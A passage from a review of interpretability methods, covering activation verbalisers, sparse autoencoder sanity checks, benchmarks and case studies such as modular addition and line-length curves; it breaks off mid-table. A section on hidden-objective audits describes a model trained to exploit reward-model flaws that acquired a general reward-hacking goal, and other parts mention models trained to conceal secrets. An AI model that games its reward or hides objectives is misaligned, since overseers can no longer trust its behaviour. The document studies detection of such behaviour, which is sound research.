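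In the middle layers, the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. But variance doesn't measure importance, so this isn't a measure of how much of the model's thinking can be put into words. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's strongest contents, the model could still judge a text's sentiment but failed almost completely at questions that need two steps of reasoning. The lens is also incomplete, because a concept that takes several tokens to name can fall outside the J-space even though the model can talk about it.

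"Verbalisable" here describes what the model is disposed to say, and people can describe some things that the model doesn't. We can call the hidden representation a character count because the researchers set the task and knew that it required one. If nobody suspected a representation, we would have neither a task nor a word in the lens to start from. Gurnee and colleagues say that the sparse autoencoder latents outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, which suggests that much of what lies outside it is mundane. But that judgement relies on descriptions of the latents, and a latent that fits no familiar description would be the hardest to count.

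If we ask a model to explain itself, we may also find a representation that our question produced. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model was reading the same passage. The model used the distinction both times, but it represented the name "adjective" only when asked for the part of speech.

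### Asking a second model about an activation

The lenses return single words. To get sentences, researchers feed an activation to a language model and let it write the description.

Patchscopes describes activations in natural language without any training. A researcher gives the model a pattern such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the one she wants to read. The model then continues the pattern and may name whatever the inserted activation represents. Barez and colleagues warn that the model was never trained with activations inserted partway through its processing, so it may lose or distort part of the content.

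LatentQA trains the describing model, or verbaliser, to answer questions about activations. Each training example contains an activation, a question about it and the correct answer. To produce an activation, the researchers might tell the target model to write its next reply with "a brief sense of triumphant hubris". The question is then how the assistant will write, and the answer is that it will convey self-assured victory. Activation oracles extend this approach with more varied training tasks, such as identifying a text's topic or predicting the text that produced an activation.

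This training assumes that the activation encodes what a reader would infer from the instruction. In LatentQA, another language model writes both the instruction and the answer without access to the activation, so the verbaliser learns to produce the reader's inference. If the target model misinterpreted the instruction, the answer marked as correct would be wrong about the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces an unsupervised method that might reduce this problem.

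### Where the description's knowledge comes from

Suppose a target model processes a text that mentions the United States, and a verbaliser reads the model's activations and answers that the currency is the dollar. The target model may have represented the dollar, or its activations may have conveyed only "United States" and the verbaliser, which has also learned about currencies, supplied the rest. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish these cases in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information that we can get from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

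They first gave an ordinary language model the text and the question, with no activations at all. They compared it with Patchscopes and with the verbaliser from LatentQA on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The same model served as target, verbaliser and baseline. These are the average scores, out of 1:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
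| LatentQA verbaliser | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Earlier researchers had used these facts to show that verbalisers work. The verbalisers never saw the text, so they must have got some information from the activations. But the name of the country would be enough to explain their scores.

Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama. On average, this Llama's answers were about as accurate as the verbaliser's, though they were less accurate on questions about athletes. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the input text and answering from information in its own weights.

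The clearest way to check whether a description comes from the target model or from the verbaliser is to use two models with different knowledge. If the verbaliser has learned which country someone called Alice comes from and the target hasn't, a faithful description shouldn't name a country. Li and colleagues ran a test based on this principle and found that verbalisers often made up answers from their own knowledge. Their descriptions seemed to reflect what the target had added to the text only when the two models had similar knowledge.

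This is a serious problem for the most interesting use of these methods, finding out when a model has learned something false or strange, because the two models' knowledge is most likely to differ in those cases. The study's main experiments covered two methods and fairly small models, so they don't show that every verbaliser has the problem to the same degree.

### A search engine for activations

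Activation oracles have since passed a harder test, in which the answer isn't in the input. The test uses 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The methods receive only the activations for a prompt like "give me a hint", not the model's reply. All 20 versions get the same prompts, so neither the prompt nor the oracle's general knowledge can reveal which word belongs to which version.

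*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reports that an activation oracle named the secret word, or a closely related one, in 80% of trials. This is good evidence that an oracle can convey something about the target beyond the text the target was reading.

However, they had built a much simpler competitor called HARP, which did nearly as well. They ran about 3,900 documents through the model and stored 26 million activations, each with the text around it. To interpret a new activation, a language model acting as an agent does the following:

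1. It looks up the stored activations that are most similar.
2. It reads the texts that go with them and proposes a common theme, such as music.
3. It averages some of the matching activations to get a direction for the theme.
4. It removes that direction from the original activation and searches again for a second theme.

The agent needed only one search for the secret words. The table compares its results with those of the activation oracle and a public SAE. In the first two rows, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The other rows give the share of correct answers.

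| Task | HARP | Oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| The same, against closely related texts | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Secret word | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| User's gender, which the model conceals | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Balasubramanian and Feizi claim in their abstract that HARP beats both alternatives at eliciting secrets, which is true for gender but not for the secret words. They conclude more broadly that the trained methods don't yet extract much that a search of stored examples couldn't find. The results support this for tasks whose answers people can state and check, but they can't show whether an SAE or an oracle might find something nobody knew to test for.

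HARP also depends heavily on the documents in its database. It did poorly at summarising bills from the US Congress until Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal texts. Adding documents is much easier than retraining an SAE, but they knew which kind was missing because they had the bills. Given an activation of unknown meaning, the agent would find the nearest texts and describe their common theme even if the database lacked relevant ones. People did much the same when they read neuron 221's strongest examples in a single dataset.

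Each of the ten concepts in the first row of the table came from the automatic description of an SAE latent, and the SAE's score measures how well that latent detected the concept. The score was 0.70, which is far from reliable. HARP built a new direction for each concept from 25 example sentences about it and scored 0.89. The descriptions therefore named concepts that the model's activations do distinguish, but they described the latents poorly.

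### New words for a model's concepts

All these methods describe components in words we already have. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new ones, such as sentiment$_M$ for OpenAI's sentiment neuron. A useful new word should be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to tell us something.

They also tested whether language models could learn new words. One word let them control the length of the model's responses, and another made the responses more varied. These experiments show that people can use a new word to control a model's behaviour. But people already have the concepts of length and variety, so nobody learned a concept that only the machine had.

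One objection is that someone would have to explain the new word in old ones. If a researcher can say exactly how sentiment$_M$ differs from sentiment, the new word is just an abbreviation for her explanation, and if she can't, her readers don't know what it means.

This overlooks that people learn most words, such as "red", from examples rather than definitions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned them from chess positions. A reader could likewise learn sentiment$_M$ from texts that do and don't activate the neuron. We could then test her by asking her to sort new texts and measuring the purity and coverage of her choices.

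People who learn a word from examples may notice a different similarity from the one intended, a risk that definitions reduce. Someone who saw only Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver might conclude that the new word means "city". The objection that coining a word explains nothing by itself is therefore right. SAE latents are already numbered, and a name like "latent 4,221" avoids every human assumption but gives no information about what the latent represents. A coined word becomes more useful than a number only after people have practised using it and had their mistakes corrected. They could do that for a few important concepts, but hardly for the tens of thousands of latents in one dictionary.

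## Tests with known answers and random controls

A description of a latent is useful only if the latent corresponds to something the network represents. Researchers can't check this for most latents because they have no independent list of what the network represents. They have therefore set up some cases where they know the right answers in advance, and others where the network has learned nothing, so any sign of learned features must be false. In a few cases, someone has hidden something in a model for others to find.

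### Chess and Othello positions

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small transformers. One was Othello-GPT, in which probes had already found the state of the board. The other had the same architecture and was trained on 16 million human chess games. Although it received the games only as lists of moves, it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

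They then listed properties that an SAE should find, such as "there is a white knight on f3". For chess, 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 properties, and for Othello, two colours of disc give 128. A program can work out from the moves which properties hold, so the labels don't depend on human judgement.

The researchers used two measures. For coverage, they find the single latent that best detects each property, calculate its F1 score, and average these scores over all the properties. For board reconstruction, they use the latents together. In 1,000 games, they record which properties hold at least 95% of the time when a given latent is active. In another 1,000 games, they predict a property whenever any of its recorded latents is active, and compare the predicted board with the real one. These are the best scores for each method:

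| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An SAE with a coverage of 0.48 could have perfect detectors for about half of the properties or mediocre detectors for all of them, so the score doesn't mean that the SAE found 48% of the properties.

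The gap between coverage and reconstruction shows that the SAE splits board properties across latents. Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and four latents each fire in a different 25 of them, perhaps because each responds to a common arrangement of several pieces. None of the four fires without the knight, but each misses three quarters of the cases, so its F1 score is 0.4. Together they fire in all 100 positions. The SAE's latents therefore contain most of the information about the board, but few of them match a property on the list.

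Even a useless latent can score above zero on coverage. One that fired in every position would score 0.4 for a property that holds in a quarter of them. In Othello, discs fill about half the board on average, so each colour occupies roughly a quarter of the squares, and a coverage score of 0.52 is less impressive than it first appears. Reconstruction avoids this problem by requiring 95% precision.

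The probes' scores show that the activations contain almost everything on the list, so Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the SAEs miss some of what the network represents. But the probes were trained with labels for exactly these properties, while the SAEs were trained without labels.

Karvonen and colleagues had to know something about the network even though their labels were indisputable. The latents tended to track "my king" rather than "the white king", as expected from the Othello probes, so they used only activations from just before White's move, when both descriptions refer to the same piece.

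The list also limits which latents can raise the score. One chess latent responded whenever a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. Karvonen and colleagues had a second list for strategic properties like this one, chosen from their knowledge of the game. A latent that matches neither list adds nothing to the score, whether it detects something trivial or a concept that no player has named. They acknowledge that their measures are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions".

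The board-property measures are still useful for comparing SAEs. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good by the usual measures, such as reconstruction error, but the larger ones did better on the board properties.

### Features that the experimenters invented

Researchers can also know the right answers by generating the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, so the superposition hypothesis was true by construction. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right average number active at once, which nobody could know for a real network.

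When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs instead of the number per input. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its latents. The ordinary TopK design recovered 99.9% of the features.

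In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them very common.

An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features. One constructed example is enough to show this, and TopK's success when all features were equally common shows that the task was possible. But the experiment doesn't show that TopK is the best design for language models. TopK had no such advantage on real activations, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the simplified setup. The invented features also occurred independently, unlike most things a language model has to represent.

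### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights can't have learned any concepts, so a score meant to show that a method has found learned features should be much lower for such a network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

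They trained SAEs on each ordinary model and on several random versions of it. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that represent each token at the start, and randomised everything else. They also used each model as it was before training.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then described 100 latents from each SAE. To score a description, the same model classified whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a set of texts. For the largest Pythia model, the descriptions scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. The gap was wider in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

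One control did score close to chance. It gave each token a new random starting list every time the token appeared, so the network's input didn't indicate that two occurrences of "cat" were the same word.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, and here the trained and random networks did differ. In the random networks, most latents responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. However, the spread was also high in the control with meaningless starting lists, where there was nothing to abstract. A wide spread is therefore a sign of learned abstraction only if the latent also has an accurate description.

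### What a random network passes on

One reply to these results is that a random network still receives real text, and its activations can preserve some of the text's structure. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few features,

$$x = Dz$$

where $z$ lists the strengths of the features and $D$ contains their directions. If the layer multiplies this input by random weights $W$, the output is

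$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The strengths are the same as before, and only the directions have changed. An SAE could therefore find the same features in the output.

Real layers also contain functions such as ReLU, so Heap and colleagues ran small experiments with networks that include them. Sparse structure in the input survived a random two-layer network. Gaussian noise became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network, so random networks may also create some sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects explains their main result.

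The reply is right that the SAE's latents are not necessarily artifacts. If a latent in a random network responds only to the word "serendipitous", "serendipitous" describes it correctly. The activation carries that information, so it represents the word in the weakest of the three senses that Baker and colleagues distinguish. But this does not show that the network learned the concept.

A high description score therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned, wherever the structure in random networks comes from. Heap and colleagues claim only this, not that SAEs find as much in random networks as in trained ones.

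The chess and Othello results support the same distinction. On a chess network with random weights, the best SAE scored 0.01 for board reconstruction, compared with 0.85 on the trained network. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because words are sparse in a way that lines up with concepts, whereas useful chess concepts need not be rare. Another, simpler reason may be that the word "serendipitous" is already in the input, while the piece on f3 has to be worked out from all the moves so far. A random network can pass on the moves without working out the board. Random controls are therefore more informative for properties that a network has to compute than for ones it could copy from its input.

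### Making parts of the SAE random

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model trained and made part of the SAE random. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions and trained the decoder and the thresholds. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

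They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on several tasks. For concept detection, they used labels to find the latent most closely related to a concept, such as a person's profession, and trained a classifier on that latent alone (chance is 0.5). For causal editing, they tried to change one fact about a subject without affecting others. For example, they replaced some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. A trained mask chose which latents to replace. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

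| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.88 for the SAE version that stayed near its random start and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. One random baseline scores best on concept detection and another on causal editing, but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every task. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong.

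The paper's own statistical tests also count against the claim. Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, detected concepts significantly better in 21, and were significantly better at causal editing in 20. Each version was trained only three times, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

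The baselines are also less random than they sound. Take a random starting direction $r$ and a real feature $f$ at right angles to it. The direction

$$w = 0.8r + 0.6f$$

satisfies the 0.8 limit, but it has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the random starting directions have practically no chance of lying within the limit of any particular feature. That is true, but a latent doesn't have to point exactly at a feature to be useful. With a limit of 0.95, its greatest possible similarity to such a feature falls to about 0.31. Scores fell too, to 0.637 for detection and 0.681 for editing, though not by much.

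With a random decoder, training still determined what each latent responded to, because that depends on the encoder, so it isn't surprising that those latents could detect concepts. The most striking results came from the random encoder, whose latents responded to random directions. About 30% of them still had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7, and the best single latent for a concept detected it with a score of 0.638. There were 73,728 latents to choose from, so some were likely to correlate with almost any concept. Similarly, in BERT, random directions gave patterns as often as neurons did.

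These comparisons show that a score of 0.72 means little unless we know what a partly random SAE would score. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, and the comparisons don't show that training an SAE achieves nothing.

### Competing with simpler methods

An SAE can beat a random baseline and still be a poor tool if something simpler works better. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares SAEs with simpler methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model to include the concept in its answers.

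The benchmark takes its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contain it. The supervised methods could learn from 144 labelled examples per concept. One of them, difference-in-means, finds a direction by comparing average activations on texts with and without the concept, as in the sleeper-agent study. The detection test includes difficult cases, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

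For steering, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge regardless of the question would therefore fail.

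Simple prompting steered the models best, and fine-tuning came second. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both steering and detection. They had also failed to beat ordinary probes in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues and in the chess and Othello tests.

In AxBench, a bad description can make a good latent fail, because the benchmark tests the latent on the concept in its description. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to separate the quality of the latents from the quality of their labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag, and steered Gemma 2 9B with those latents.

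On several forums, the selected latents scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, did in AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents using the latents' usual automatic descriptions, the scores were about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported. So the improvement probably didn't come from more generous scoring.

The selected latents did better than random ones even with their old automatic descriptions, so the choice of latents mattered as well as the labels. The selection included a check on each latent's effect on the model's output, but omitting this check made only a modest difference. So latents that respond to a topic often also make the model write about it, and that effect is better evidence for a label than a list of the examples that activate the latent most strongly.

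But the comparison with LoRA is not quite fair. The LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA again on the new ones. Prompting improved when they switched to the simpler forum tags, so LoRA might have improved too. They also compared the best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents with a random sample. This shows that the dictionary contains some good latents, but not that a typical latent is good. The paper's subtitle claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the SAEs still did worse than prompting.

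The rescue also required human labels, so it isn't evidence that SAEs work well without them. A researcher with labeled posts about baseball could use them to train a probe.

### Why losing doesn't settle the question of discovery

AxBench is open to the objection that Peng and colleagues raise against such comparisons, because each of its tasks begins with a named concept. Difference-in-means needs examples of the concept and prompting needs a word for it, so neither method works for a concept nobody has thought of.

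A latent that misses half the cases of its concept gets a low detection score in AxBench. But if nobody had suspected the concept, a researcher could still learn from that latent what to label, as in the study of news headlines.

A bad result on known concepts is some evidence about unknown ones. If an SAE misses a third of the properties we can check, we have no reason to expect it to do better on those we can't. Absorption also makes it likely that a latent for an unfamiliar concept will have gaps that nobody notices. So AxBench gives good reason not to trust an SAE's latents as detectors, but it doesn't measure how often an SAE would give a researcher an idea she would otherwise have missed. To measure that, someone has to know the answer and withhold it from the people searching for it.

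### Hidden objectives

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a test with a known answer. They trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also began to exploit flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

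Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their techniques included SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

This is better evidence for discovery than any score on a list of named concepts, because the successful teams had to work out for themselves what was wrong. The SAE's contribution is much less clear, because the teams with SAEs could also have found the answer in the training data, which included documents describing the flaws. With only four teams, differences in luck and skill could also explain much of the result. A fairer test would give several teams the same access to everything else and let only half of them use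 the SAE.

Smaller tests are easier to repeat. The secret-word test of 2026 compared methods directly, unlike the audit by four teams. In that test, an SAE did worse than both an activation oracle and HARP. But the investigators already knew they were looking for a word, whereas the teams in the larger audit had to decide what kind of thing to look for, as they would with a model whose problems nobody had planted.

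Even in a blind audit, someone has to choose the secret, and people naturally choose one they can describe. The three successful teams found an objective they hadn't thought of, but they could recognise and explain it once they saw it. A method could pass every such audit and still miss a representation that nobody has a concept for.

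## Case studies of unexpected findings

Researchers sometimes find unexpected features that nobody planted in a network, such as the high-low frequency detectors in Inception v1. Surprise is some evidence that the researchers did not simply read their expectations into the network. But artefacts can be surprising too. Neuron 221 in BERT seemed to respond to questions about songs, but only in one dataset. Unexpected findings therefore need the same tests as expected ones.

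### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had one layer, with 512 neurons in its MLP, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

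The researchers wanted to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Their network began answering new examples correctly after about 10,000 passes through its training data. Early in the project, one of the researchers noticed what the paper calls a "surprising periodicity". When they plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of inputs, it rose and fell at regular intervals.

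A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network instead turns each number into an angle. It uses frequencies of the form $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, and for each frequency it does the following:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, which mark a point on a circle, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

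$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

3. The output weights give every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$. It also reaches 1 when $c$ is 113 less than $a+b$, because 113 steps make $k$ complete turns of the circle. The network therefore needs no separate step to subtract 113.

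The same method works on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, we start with angles of 270 and 150 degrees. The identities give the total a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, which is the position of 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, 3 scores about 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers and $k = 1$, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours about 0.998, a gap too small to be reliable. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

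To recognise this method, the researchers had to know Fourier analysis, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list can be rewritten this way, so the evidence is how few waves the network's weights needed. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had a noticeable size in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used only five of them. Someone who didn't know Fourier analysis might still have seen the repeating pattern in the plots, but would have had no reason to look for trigonometric identities in the weights. If the network had used a method that no mathematician had described, the researchers might not have recognised it from the plots.

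The researchers then tested the explanation by changing the network. The table shows the loss, which measures the error in the network's predictions. Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
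| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP that carry the cosines and sines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The network did slightly better without the parts that the explanation leaves out, but the loss was already so close to zero that this makes no practical difference. The last row is more important because it shows that the network can't do the task without the ten directions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not, so the damage depended on which frequency was removed.

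Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training. They took copies of the network from different stages, kept only the five frequencies in each copy's output, and measured how well it did. This score began to improve after about 1,400 passes, although the network's answers to new pairs stayed poor for roughly another 8,000. The wave method had therefore developed gradually, well before the sudden improvement in accuracy.

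The analysis gave broadly consistent results when repeated with other random seeds, network sizes and prime numbers, and published code reproduces it. These checks make this one of the most secure explanations of a trained network, but the network performed only one task, and the analysis took a lot of manual work.

### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Many documents, such as emails and court rulings, break their lines at a fixed width. To continue one, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. This is hard because the model receives tokens, and nothing in the input states how many characters each token contains.

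In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. The model correctly predicts a line break, with probability 0.79.

The researchers first tried to understand this with probes and by swapping activations, which they report "turned out poorly". They had not yet distinguished the current line's character count from the line width, and they didn't expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks. They had also assumed that a count would lie along a single direction.

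A linear probe based on the assumption that the model stores the character count along a line explains 98.5% of the count's variance after the first layer. A researcher who stopped there could have reported this score as evidence for the assumption.

A sparse dictionary, in this case a crosscoder with 10 million latents, provided a better starting point. Tracing which latents affected the prediction led to two that were active just before "aluminum" and seemed to respond to positions in the line, one between about 35 and 55 characters and the other between about 45 and 65. A wider search found ten such latents with overlapping ranges, which grew wider at higher character counts.

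Neighbouring latents rose and fell together so smoothly that the researchers suspected the latents were approximating a curve. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. In those dimensions, the counts lie along a twisting curve that looks partly like a helix.

The curve makes it easier to compare the current count with the line width. Suppose the counts lie around one circle and the line widths around another. If an attention head turns the first circle by five steps and multiplies the two positions together, the result is largest when the count is five below the width. If both quantities lay on straight lines instead, the product would keep growing as the count increased and would not indicate that the line of text was about to end.

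The researchers found attention heads that align the directions for counts with the directions for widths. Before a head's transformation, the two sets of directions had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the direction for a count had a similarity close to 1 with the direction for a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, and after finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that other heads would make the distinctions it could not.

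Deleting the curve's dimensions harmed the model's predictions much more than deleting random ones, and almost only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed the model's prediction of a line break as if the line were shorter or longer.

Their most original test was a kind of visual illusion. Some of the heads that count from the previous line break also respond to the symbols "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that record changes to code. The researchers predicted that inserting these symbols into ordinary text would disturb the count. When they put "@@" into the aluminum example, keeping the line the same length, the model no longer favoured a line break. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect mostly came from code. Pairs that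 drew more of the heads' attention also tended to have a larger effect. This result would be hard to explain if the researchers had imagined the mechanism.

### What guided the search for the curve

The dictionary found latents without using labels, but their meaning wasn't clear at first. Dozens seemed related to line breaks, and reading their strongest examples didn't show how they differed. The researchers worked out their roles only after wrapping ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and measuring each latent at every character count. The dictionary had helped them find the right quantities, but they tested those quantities with labels that depended on the concept of a character count.

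The curve had precedents too. Earlier work had found circles for days and months, and Chris Olah had predicted ripples like those in the curve. Neuroscientists had described place cells, which respond when an animal is in a particular place, much as each latent responds to a range of positions in the line. Barez and colleagues mention that researchers who inspected neurons by hand in an older kind of network in 2015 and 2016 had already found some that track line length. The surprising parts were therefore the form of the representation and the way the heads use it, not the fact that a language model tracks line length.

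Finding a curve is much harder without a known quantity such as a character count. Gurnee and colleagues describe their success as "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and call for methods that detect such shapes without supervision. The J-lens would not have been enough, because in a similar task it showed no character counts unless researchers asked for them.

Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments because Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the researchers shared diagrams of the latents involved in a similar prediction by two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. Other groups had found periodic representations of numbers in language models, some shaped like a helix, which makes the curve more plausible.

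*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives more mixed evidence. An idealised helix explained only 18% of the variance in a model's activations over counts from 20 to 300, and only 19% after fine-tuning on line breaking. Deleting the helix's dimensions had little effect at shorter line widths and more at longer ones.

The study also fine-tuned models to represent the count in a particular shape. Models trained towards a helix misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, those trained towards an evenly spaced line by 8.4, and those trained directly on the task by 4.6.

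A helix seems to be a more useful shape for counting than a line, but we can't assume that one helix describes every model. The poor fit doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the idealised helix has three dimensions while the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku has six, and the longest lines in the newer test had twice as many characters as the longest in the original.

### Chess ideas without names

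The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have. They hypothesized that such concepts existed but did not know in advance what the concepts would be.

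AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations of the game. The researchers looked for a direction along which the activations were higher at every step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of the rejected ones. Many directions can meet this condition, so they chose sparse ones, with few large entries. They used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because an idea that separates a strong version from a slightly weaker one is probably advanced.

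This search doesn't require anyone to name a concept, but it assumes that concepts are directions and that each one motivates a sequence of moves. The researchers then applied two filters:

- **Whether another network could learn the concept.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on new ones. They required a student that rarely chose the same moves as the teacher before the lesson. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
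- **Whether the concept was new.** They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and checked which set of activations could better reconstruct the concept's direction. They kept only concepts that AlphaZero's games reconstructed better, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

The second filter measures human knowledge only roughly. A grandmaster may understand an idea that never comes up in a sample of games, and the comparison uses AlphaZero's representation of those games rather than the players' understanding of them.

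Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
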